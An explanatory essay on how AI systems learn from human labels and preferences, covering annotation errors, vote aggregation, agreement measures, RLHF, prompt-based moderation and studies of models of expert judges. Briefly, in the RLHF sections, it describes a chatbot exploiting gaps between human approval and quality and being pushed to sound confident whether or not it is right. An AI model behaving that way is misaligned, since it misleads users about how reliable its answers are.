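# Why AI systems trained on human judgements inherit human limits, and when their judgement can be relied on

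## How human judgements become training data

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from judgements that people have made. A company that wants a filter for abusive comments, or a tool that finds tumours on scans, usually pays people to record an answer for each of thousands of examples rather than writing out rules. A learning program then fits a statistical model to those answers, and the model can produce answers for examples nobody has looked at. Computer scientists call this supervised learning. *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) lists medical diagnosis and the identification of astronomical phenomena among its uses. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly in a related way, from people's choices between possible replies.

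A *label* is a human judgement attached to an example, such as "hate speech" or "answer A is better". The person who supplies it is an *annotator*, who may be a crowd worker paid by the task, a professional moderator, an editor or a physician. The model learns its task from the labels, so its output can repeat the annotators' mistakes and oversights.

### One rude post, from guideline to test

Suppose someone posts a photo of a home-made cake on social media, and a friend replies, "That is the ugliest cake I have ever seen, you muppet. Save me a slice." The reply is rude but harmless. Should a filter flag it?

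The platform starts from a written guideline. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, has one called "rude". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives its scope as "rude or impolite content, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". That wording doesn't settle whether the label applies to the cake reply, so annotation teams add their own rules for borderline cases like it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which labelled Reddit comments, counted a rude comment as a personal attack if it did not engage with the comment it answered. The cake reply probably wouldn't count as a personal attack under that rule, but it might under another team's.

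Three annotators label the post separately. Two choose "rude" and one chooses "acceptable", so "rude" goes into the data set, usually without a record of the dissenting vote. The developers then treat "rude" as the *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct when they train or test a system, even though the ground truth is often, as here, only the annotators' majority view.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, followed the same steps with Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowd workers whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, after testing several wordings of the question and choosing the one that produced the most agreement. They removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions. Each of 115,737 comments got at least ten labels. Only about 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to learn from, so they added comments that users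 had written around the time they were blocked from Wikipedia.

They then split the data at random in the ratio 3:1:1 for training, tuning and testing. In training, the model gives each comment a score, and the program compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's numerical settings to shrink the difference. After many comments, the settings reflect which strings of letters tend to go with attacks. The model is never given the guideline itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. According to Wulczyn and colleagues, the score from a model trained on majority labels is the estimated probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack. It does not measure rudeness itself. The platform picks a threshold and acts on comments that score above it.

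The developers test the model on the comments they kept back and count how often its output matches the label. But those labels came from the same annotators working under the same guideline. If the majority was wrong about the cake post and others like it, a model that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that avoids it. Geiger and colleagues warn that systematic flaws are therefore hard to find by testing on data held out from the original set.

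### How labels go wrong

Suppose the correct answer for the cake post is "acceptable". The data set could have ended up with "rude" in several ways, and these need different remedies.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement. It separates momentary slips, caused by fatigue or distraction, from an annotator's consistent tendencies and from difficulty in the example itself. A slip is a *random error*, a labelling mistake that varies by chance from one annotator or occasion to the next. Majority voting is good at removing these errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

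Or perhaps none of the annotators knew that "muppet" is a mild tease in British English. Then most of them would make the same mistake on every post of this kind, which is called a *shared error*. Adding a hundred annotators with the same background would only make the mistake look correct, because most of them would repeat it. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

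A *coverage gap* is a kind of case or consideration that the labelled examples leave out. In the Bluesky study, the annotators judged each post without the conversation around it, a limitation that Majumdar and colleagues say matters especially for "rude". Such data don't record that the baker and the critic are friends. Even if each label is a fair reading of the words on the screen, a model trained on these labels cannot learn from them how teasing between friends differs from a stranger's insult.

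### Counting votes and weighing them

Plain majority vote takes the most frequent label and treats all annotators as equally reliable. A softer version records the share of annotators who chose each label, so the cake post enters the data as two-thirds "rude" and one-third "acceptable". Wulczyn and colleagues found that models trained on these shares were better even at predicting the majority label than models trained on the majority label itself.

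A more elaborate method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer erred in compiling patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their procedure can start from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It compares each annotator's labels with that guess to estimate how often the annotator gives each label to each kind of case. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable answer for every example, giving more weight to the more informative annotators. The new answers give new error rates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stabilise. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses this method as a standard baseline alongside majority vote.

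Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example whose numbers fit the cake post. Suppose 20% of all posts are rude, and the method has arrived at these estimates:

| Annotator | Calls a rude post "rude" | Calls an acceptable post "rude" | Vote on the cake post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | rude |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | rude |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | acceptable |

The relative weight of these three votes is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 if the post is rude, and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 if it is acceptable. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the post is rude, even though two of the three annotators called it rude. The probability is low because those two annotators often call acceptable posts rude, and because rude posts are uncommon.

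*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve annotators who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered the right label for 79.4% of items, and Dawid and Skene's method did so for 88.1%. That advantage depends on the assumption that annotators' mistakes are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. When annotators share an error, their wrong answers seem to confirm one another, and the method can rate those annotators as reliable.

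### Measuring agreement

Research teams usually publish a figure for *inter-annotator agreement*, how often annotators give the same label to the same example. A raw percentage flatters them when one label dominates, because two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of examples on which two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

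In the Reddit study, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments, and yet *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* reports a kappa of only 0.69. One set of counts that would produce both figures is this:

| | B: attack | B: no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A: no attack | 2 | 91 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (5 + 91)/100 = 0.96. The agreement expected by chance is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. So κ = (0.96 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87) = 0.69. The table also shows that at least one annotator saw an attack in nine of the comments, but both did in only five of them.

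Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.813 on their 4,000 posts. Most disagreements were over rudeness, intolerance and threats. A high kappa indicates that annotators label consistently, but it does not establish that the labels are right. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two answers and so agree perfectly.

### Learning from comparisons

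Some tasks have no short list of labels to choose from. When a chatbot is asked for a good-humoured answer to the cake post, for example, nobody could list all the correct replies in advance. But people can pick the better of two replies, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on that ability.

The starting point is a language model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text before any task-specific labels come in. Developers usually train it next on sample replies that people have written. Then the model generates two or more replies to the same prompt, and annotators choose between them. From these choices the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which assigns each reply a single number r. The numbers have to fit this formula:

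P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reply scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and with a two-point lead it rises to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply would not change them. The scores are based on what these annotators preferred, not on an outside standard of quality.

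The formula also represents disagreement through the size of the lead. If two-thirds of the annotators prefer a teasing reply to a polite one, the best-fitting lead for the teasing reply is about 0.69 points. The lead is the same whether every annotator wavers between the two replies or a consistent third of them dislikes being teased.

In the last stage, the chatbot generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. No person has to read these replies. If annotators tended to favour confident answers, this stage would push the chatbot to sound confident whether or not it was right.

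### Giving the model the rule itself

A pretrained language model can also take the guideline directly. The developer puts the policy and the post into one prompt, and the model returns a decision, with few or no labels made for that policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), at the audio company Spotify, describe this shift in *Policy-as-Prompt*. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that the content violates the policy, then applying a threshold. A platform that wants to permit teasing between friends can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and retraining.

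The approach works well enough to compete with systems in use. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, the best model that Majumdar and colleagues tested with the full written policy had an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that deserved it with the share of offending posts the system caught; 1 is perfect.)

The process still depends on human judgement. People wrote the policy and most of the text from which the model learned what "rude" usually means. OpenAI first trained its internal version of such a tool by rewarding it for matching the decisions of human experts. Palla and colleagues note that checking whether a prompt conveys the policy's intent often means comparing the model's decisions with human labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports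 that the larger of its two released models matched the human labels 46.3% of the time on a hard internal test, which required the right answer under several policies at once. The company adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of what a community values, which a prompt alone does not supply.

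A written rule doesn't settle how to label the cake post either. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, one model often chose "rude" where another, with the same Bluesky policy, chose "safe". Two of the researchers independently reviewed those cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much a system can know beyond what its trainers knew. Some expect very little, because a model fitted to people's answers will also reproduce their mistakes. Others think a system can do better than the people who taught it by pooling many imperfect judgements and drawing on what it learned in pretraining. Some doubt that there was ever a single right answer about the cake.

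## The case that trained systems reproduce their trainers' errors

Training adjusts a model until its output fits the labels as closely as possible, without reference to the correct answers. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, a closer fit reproduces it more faithfully. O'Reilly's *Hand Labeling Considered Harmful*, a popular statement of this pessimistic view, argues that models detect the biases in hand-made labels and "replicate them at scale". One of its authors runs a company that sells an alternative to hand labelling, so the essay is advocacy, but its claim has a mathematical basis.

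### What training fits

Most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity called *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly a model's estimates predict the labels. Take "muppet" again, the mild British tease that annotators from elsewhere may mistake for an insult. Suppose a comment containing the word is harmless, and a share p of annotators flag it as abusive anyway. The model gives the comment a number q, its estimate of the chance that an annotator will flag it. Averaged over the annotators, the cross-entropy is

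L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − p)/(q(1 − q))

The slope is zero only at q = p, and L falls as q approaches p from either side, so training moves the estimate towards the annotators' share. If p is 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 gives a cross-entropy of 0.67. An estimate of 0.1 would be much nearer the truth about a harmless comment, but it gives a cross-entropy of 1.42, and further training would raise the estimate towards 0.6.

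Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the result for any number of categories. The target is the same whether the model receives the annotators' shares or one randomly drawn vote at a time. The average adjustment to the model's raw scores is proportional to the gap between its probabilities and the annotators' shares, and it reaches zero when the two match.

In the notation of probability, training drives the model towards P(label | input), the chance that an annotator would give the label. What the platform wants is P(truth | input). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, set out how the two are related:

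P(label is "abusive" | input) = (1 − m) × T + w × (1 − T)

Here T is the chance that the comment really is abusive, m is the rate at which annotators miss abuse of this kind, and w is the rate at which they flag harmless comments of this kind. For a harmless comment T is 0, so the right side equals w, and the model learns the annotators' error rate and outputs it as the probability of abuse.

A developer can work backwards from the labels to the truth only by knowing m, the rate at which annotators miss abusive comments, and w, the rate at which they wrongly flag harmless ones. If 60% of annotators flag a comment, it could be a harmless comment that annotators wrongly flag 60% of the time or an abusive one that they miss 40% of the time, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone.

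Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error. With 100 independent labels on such comments, the observed share of flags will typically be within about five percentage points of 60%, and with 10,000 it will typically be within about half a point. Random errors average out as the data grow, so the estimate gets closer to 60%, but the correct figure is zero.

Reward models also inherit their trainers' errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a chatbot in training can exploit any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

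### What a threshold does to an error

So far the model has only copied the annotators' judgements. But a platform has to either flag a comment or leave it up, and that decision can worsen or remove an error the model copied from the annotators.

Suppose the filter flags a comment whenever the model's estimate exceeds 50%. If annotators wrongly flag "muppet" comments 60% of the time, the model's estimate for each of them is about 60%, so the filter flags them all and the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. If annotators wrongly flag them 40% of the time, the estimate is about 40%, so the filter flags none of them and the error disappears.

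The outcome depends on which side of the threshold the error rate falls:

| Annotators wrongly flag the phrase | Filter set at 30% | Filter set at 50% | Filter set at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | always flags it | always flags it | never flags it |
| 40% of the time | always flags it | never flags it | never flags it |

A platform that wants to catch more abuse might choose a 30% threshold, which would flag both phrases every time. A 70% threshold flags neither, but it also misses any abusive phrase that annotators recognise only 65% of the time. Menon and colleagues prove that label errors don't change the best classifier at the 50% threshold if annotators are wrong less than half the time on every kind of example, and equally often in both directions. They also show that this guarantee doesn't hold at other thresholds.

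The effect of wrong labels depends partly on the learning method. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, flipped 30% of training labels at random in a simulation where nine in ten examples belonged to one class. With more training examples, two standard methods came close to the lowest achievable error rate, 7%. A third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed above that rate however many examples it had.

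Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the annotators' leanings, as the threshold does. If three annotators each independently flag a phrase 60% of the time, the majority flags it 65% of the time. If each flags it 40% of the time, the majority rate falls to 35%.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of female health workers, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", with nothing visible to tell them apart. The most accurate guess for each new photograph is "nurse", so the classifier labels every one "nurse". *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that always choosing the likeliest category distorts the totals most in the hardest cases, where the input carries no information about the answer, and not at all when the classifier is perfect.

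The bias can also build up when people post the machine's tags online and developers collect them as training data for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto show that if each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total stays below δ × (m + k)/m, where m is now the number of new human-labelled examples per round and k is the number of machine-labelled ones. With four machine labels for every human one, that limit is five times δ.

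Real networks don't always apply the threshold as cleanly as the example suggests. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the cats as objects in a set of animal and object pictures, then trained a network to tell animals from objects until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Most cats still carried the right label, so a classifier that always chose the likelier answer would have classified new cats as animals. The network instead classified about 30% of them as objects. Its classification of other animals was largely unaffected, although nobody had told it which animals were cats. A filter of this kind would flag the 40% phrase about 40% of the time, neither amplifying the error nor removing it.

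A network's design partly determines how far it memorises wrong labels. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, compared networks over 2,700 training runs on 30 data sets with noisy labels. Densely connected networks memorised the errors, while a sparser design suppressed this memorisation.

### How gaps reach the model

A model can learn the wrong thing even when annotators make no mistakes, for instance because the labelling form has no place for what they noticed. Cook and Klawa (2025) observe in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, a paper on labelling for defence and disaster response, that teams usually fix their categories at the start of a project and find them hard to change later. Annotators who meet an ambiguous example are more likely to skip it than to ask for a new category. A team might label every vehicle on a road without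 recording whether any are abandoned, and a classifier trained on those labels would have no category for abandoned cars.

A form that allows only one answer also discards information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who must answer yes or no when both seem reasonable. Suppose six in ten raters think either answer is reasonable when asked whether a comment is toxic, and the other four think it clearly isn't. The recorded share of "yes" could be anything from 0% to 60%, depending on which answer the six choose, and the model will fit whatever share results. The team then compared five commercial language models as automatic toxicity raters. The model that ranked best on the usual forced-choice checks performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

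Missing context causes similar errors. A moderator who reads only "Keep the hell out" will probably call it toxic, but the comment before it was "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. They took 10,000 comments that annotators had labelled in isolation and had new annotators label them with the preceding comment in view. The share of annotators who saw toxicity fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since different people did the labelling, ten per comment the first time and five the second. The yes-or-no label changed for only about 5% of comments.

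Errors on the few context-sensitive comments are hard to fix after training. Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google, had learned from labels by people who saw each comment without its context. When Xenos and colleagues gave the filter the preceding comment as well, its error on context-sensitive comments shrank, but still increased with how much the context mattered.

Conversely, annotators sometimes see the whole conversation while the model gets only the comment. The same words then have different labels, and the model can at best average them. If "Keep the hell out" is hostile in 30% of conversations, the model's estimate is 0.3 in all of them, and a filter set at 50% lets every hostile use through. More labels can't fix this, because the input lacks the context that separates hostile uses from harmless ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*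 (2026) addresses the same problem in decisions by people such as judges, who may see things missing from the recorded data.

Judges' decisions create another gap, because they determine which cases get labels. A court learns whether a defendant will offend on bail only if a judge grants bail. If judges always refuse it to a certain group, the data contain no outcomes for that group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm can then only extrapolate from other defendants, and that nobody can measure its accuracy on the missing cases.

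Such holes can start with the instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding tests for which crowd workers had written questions after reading a few samples in their instructions. In one test, about 36% of the sample questions followed the pattern "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. Across all the tests, about 60% of the collected questions followed the most common sample pattern. Smaller models trained only on questions that fitted the pattern scored on average 24.5% lower on questions that didn't.

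Finally, a guideline can leave out something people care about when they judge. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented rules for office dress, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. They asked one group factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and counted a violation whenever someone said a forbidden feature was present. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each of 2,000 items under each method. The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, although the two methods should logically agree. Telling the factual group what the judgement was about didn't close the gap.

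The researchers suggest that people judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, a consideration the factual questions leave out. Models trained on the factual answers wrongly reported more violations, and they lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been made wrong. For online comments, asking people to judge violations instead of facts improved a small model by 5.5%, whereas switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels gained 2.1%.

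*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the wider problem of labels that only partly capture what decision-makers care about. Such labels can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. The paper cites work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who traced racial disparities in access to health resources to a poor choice of label.

### Why test scores miss the fault

Testing can fail to expose a bad filter when the test labels contain the same error. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test comments contain "muppet", and most annotators labelled each of them abusive. A filter that flags them matches all 50 labels. An otherwise identical filter that correctly leaves them alone scores five percentage points lower, so a developer who compares the two scores will pick the wrong filter.

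Random errors in test labels can show up in a model's score. If a quarter of yes-or-no labels are wrong purely by chance, no model can be expected to match more than about 75% of them, so a score stuck at that level is a warning. Shared errors don't limit the score in this way, because a model can learn their pattern. In the extreme case, it would score 100% on the test while getting a quarter of the examples wrong.

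Cook and Klawa tested this by corrupting a data set's labels to varying degrees and tracking the accuracy of the models they trained on it. When the training set and the validation set (the held-back examples used to check a model during development) had the same systematic errors, validation accuracy stayed high with up to 25% of the labels wrong, even though a comparison with clean labels showed that the models were getting worse. Cook and Klawa do not name the data set or the model, they present the accuracies only as curves, and one of them works for a company that sells annotation. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that shared errors can hide a model's decline than of how much they usually hide. The arithmetic above gives reason to expect this effect wherever both sets share a flaw.

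Parmar and colleagues also found patterns shared between training and test data, though they had planted none. Patterns from the annotation instructions appeared in 59% of training examples and 62% of test examples. Even after training on the full data, smaller models scored about 7% higher on questions that fitted these patterns than on the rest, so a test made mostly of such questions overstated their ability.

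*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) recommends using different annotators for the training and test sets. It tested models on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to training, and found signs of annotator bias in two of three data sets. Separating the annotators exposes one person's habits, such as a favourite phrase, but not a belief that both groups hold. If neither group knows that "muppet" is affectionate, the score will be as misleading as before.

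A single score can also hide which kind of error a model makes. Suppose two filters are each tested on 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts. One misses 100 of the hateful posts and the other flags 100 of the harmless ones, so both are 90% accurate. *Beyond Hate* (2026) distinguishes such cases by subtracting the share of harmless posts that a model flags from the share of hateful posts that it misses, which gives +20 and −20 percentage points here. This measure still depends on the labels being correct. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, notes that scoring against the majority label counts a model's agreement with a minority annotator as an error. A filter that correctly agreed with the one annotator who knew the word "muppet" would therefore get a lower score.

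### Where the argument stops

The derivation applies when labels are a system's only source of information about the answer, as was roughly true of many earlier classifiers. A modern language model has also read enormous amounts of text, including examples of British people calling their friends muppets. Training it on thousands of mistaken flags with cross-entropy still pulls its estimate towards 0.6. But those particular annotators have no influence on it if its developers give it a written policy and no labels.

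In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model working from a prompt, tended to flag too much, including religious discussion of modesty that annotators did not consider sexist, while smaller models fine-tuned for the task tended to miss prescriptive and benevolent sexism. The two kinds of model could still have similar overall scores. Terra's false alarms contradict these annotators' labels, so they can't simply be copies of them. They may still come from people, either through the text and feedback used to train the model or through the prompt, since a broader definition of sexism produced more false alarms.

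Knowledge from pretraining may also reduce the effect of a gap in the labels. On unfamiliar kinds of question, Parmar and colleagues measured a performance drop of 24.5% for smaller models and 8.3% for larger ones. They suggest the larger models may have picked up more relevant knowledge during pretraining. Both sizes were small by present standards.

Some training methods don't use human judgements of individual answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts methods into five levels by how much they still depend on people. The lowest level uses labels for individual examples. RLHF spans the lowest two levels, because the human preferences count as labels and the reusable reward model that developers fit to them is one level up. Higher levels use rewards that no longer depend on human evaluation, and then experience that people did not design. For example,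 a model can learn from a proof checker's verdicts on its proofs, which a mathematician's mistaken opinion does not affect. According to the survey, each step away from direct human supervision introduces a different source of error.

The derivation also doesn't show how often annotators share a mistake, or how large the mistake is. The filter is worse than the people who trained it at a wrong-flag rate of 60%, but better at 40%. Only measurement can settle whether real annotators' rate is high enough to make the filter worse, for example when they judge an unfamiliar dialect.

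## The case that a system can outperform the people who taught it

At a wrong-flag rate of 40%, the filter in the threshold example made fewer mistakes than the annotators who trained it. Psychologists found a similar effect when they compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, from the 1920s onwards. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts.

### Experts against formulas

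In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 early studies that compared experts with formulas. The experts weighed the facts of each case in their heads, while the formulas combined the same facts, or only some of them, by fixed rules. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

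In a 1943 study, college counsellors interviewed new students and predicted their grades. The counsellors also had each student's school record, aptitude score, personality and interest test results, an eight-page form and notes from an earlier interview. A formula that used only the school record and aptitude score predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

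Grove and Meehl also give a later count of 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the expert was clearly ahead in 8, and the other 64 showed little difference. A method counted as ahead if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. In most of the studies, the expert had more information than the formula.

But the formula in the counselling study had learned from students' actual grades, which are better training data than counsellors' opinions. A company that pays annotators to label comments usually has no such record of outcomes, so a closer comparison is a formula that learns from the experts' own judgements.

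### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Goldberg (1970) built formulas of this kind in *Man Versus Model of Man*. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used only the scores to rate each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

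Goldberg then checked the psychologists' ratings and the models' ratings against the diagnoses, using correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they imitated. The models still did better in 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg built them on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, so testing on the same patients doesn't explain the result.

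An equation that psychologists use to study judgement shows where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

model's accuracy = G × R_e

R_e is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, which was 0.46. G measures how closely the psychologist's own weighted sum tracks that best one, and averaged 0.68. Their product, 0.31, is the accuracy of the model. R_s measures how closely the psychologist follows their own formula. It averaged 0.77, which reduces the first term to 0.24. The second term is the accuracy gained from any insight that a weighted sum can't express. C averaged only 0.08, so this term adds about 0.05. (The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the measured 0.28 because the inputs are averages over 29 people.) Departing from their own formulas therefore took about 0.07 off the psychologists' accuracy and added back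 about 0.05.

Many of those departures may have been random errors. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons a clinician might rate the same profile differently on two occasions. Fitting one set of weights to hundreds of ratings averages out most such errors.

The gain was small, and it was a gain over one particular person. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39, well above the average model.

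### How much of the gain is consistency

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, found the same pattern in graduate admissions, in a study he describes in his 1979 review *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An admissions committee had rated applicants to the University of Oregon's psychology department, and the faculty rated the same students two to five years after they arrived. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later ones. A model of the committee, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, reached 0.25. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

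Dawes at first explained such results by saying that a model extracts the valid principles an expert follows and leaves out the headaches. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quotes that explanation and adds, "I was wrong." A research assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each task with weights drawn at random. Only the direction was fixed, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. On average these formulas did about as well as the models of experts, and sometimes much better. Giving every measurement the same weight worked better still. Dawes gives these correlations with the true values or later outcomes:

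| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
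| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights can perform this well because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking. If x and y are unrelated measurements on the same scale, x + 2y and 2x + y still have a correlation of 0.80. People had already done the harder part by picking the relevant measurements and working out whether each should raise or lower the prediction. In Dawes's view, people are good at that but bad at combining the measurements.

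Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the effect of weighting evidence consistently from the effect of choosing good weights. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. In the largest of the three data sets, the overall ratings correlated 0.13 with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven ratings and repeated this 10,000 times. When they drew new weights for every candidate, the average correlation was 0.12, about the same as the psychologists'. When they used the same random weights for all candidates in a run, the average was 0.24.

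The fixed random weights beat the psychologists in every run on two of the data sets and in 77% of runs on the third. The psychologists still supplied the seven ratings, so the formula replaced only the last step of their work.

Consistency helps less when the judge is already consistent or the formula is poorly suited to the data. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. Models of judges outperformed the judges themselves in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, too small to distinguish from zero. Four weather-forecasting tasks showed no gain.

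Dawes discusses an apparent exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right 74% of the time and the models of the officers were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officer they were based on. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

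A model of a judge also keeps whatever the judge consistently gets wrong. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, the model will misuse that information too. The random-weight results suggest that giving a useful clue twice the weight it deserves does little harm, but treating it as evidence for the opposite conclusion can do a great deal. Annotators who take an affectionate "muppet" as a sign of hostility make this second kind of mistake, and a model that applies their judgements more consistently will not correct it.

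### Pooling several people

Fitting a model to one judge removes that judge's off days. Combining several judges can also remove habits that they don't share.

The earlier figure of about 90% for three independent annotators, each right 80% of the time, is the sum of two probabilities. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, which makes 89.6%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

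| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

The bottom row shows that adding votes lowers accuracy on any kind of example that annotators usually get wrong. The other rows overstate the benefit of more votes for real annotators, whose mistakes are often not independent.

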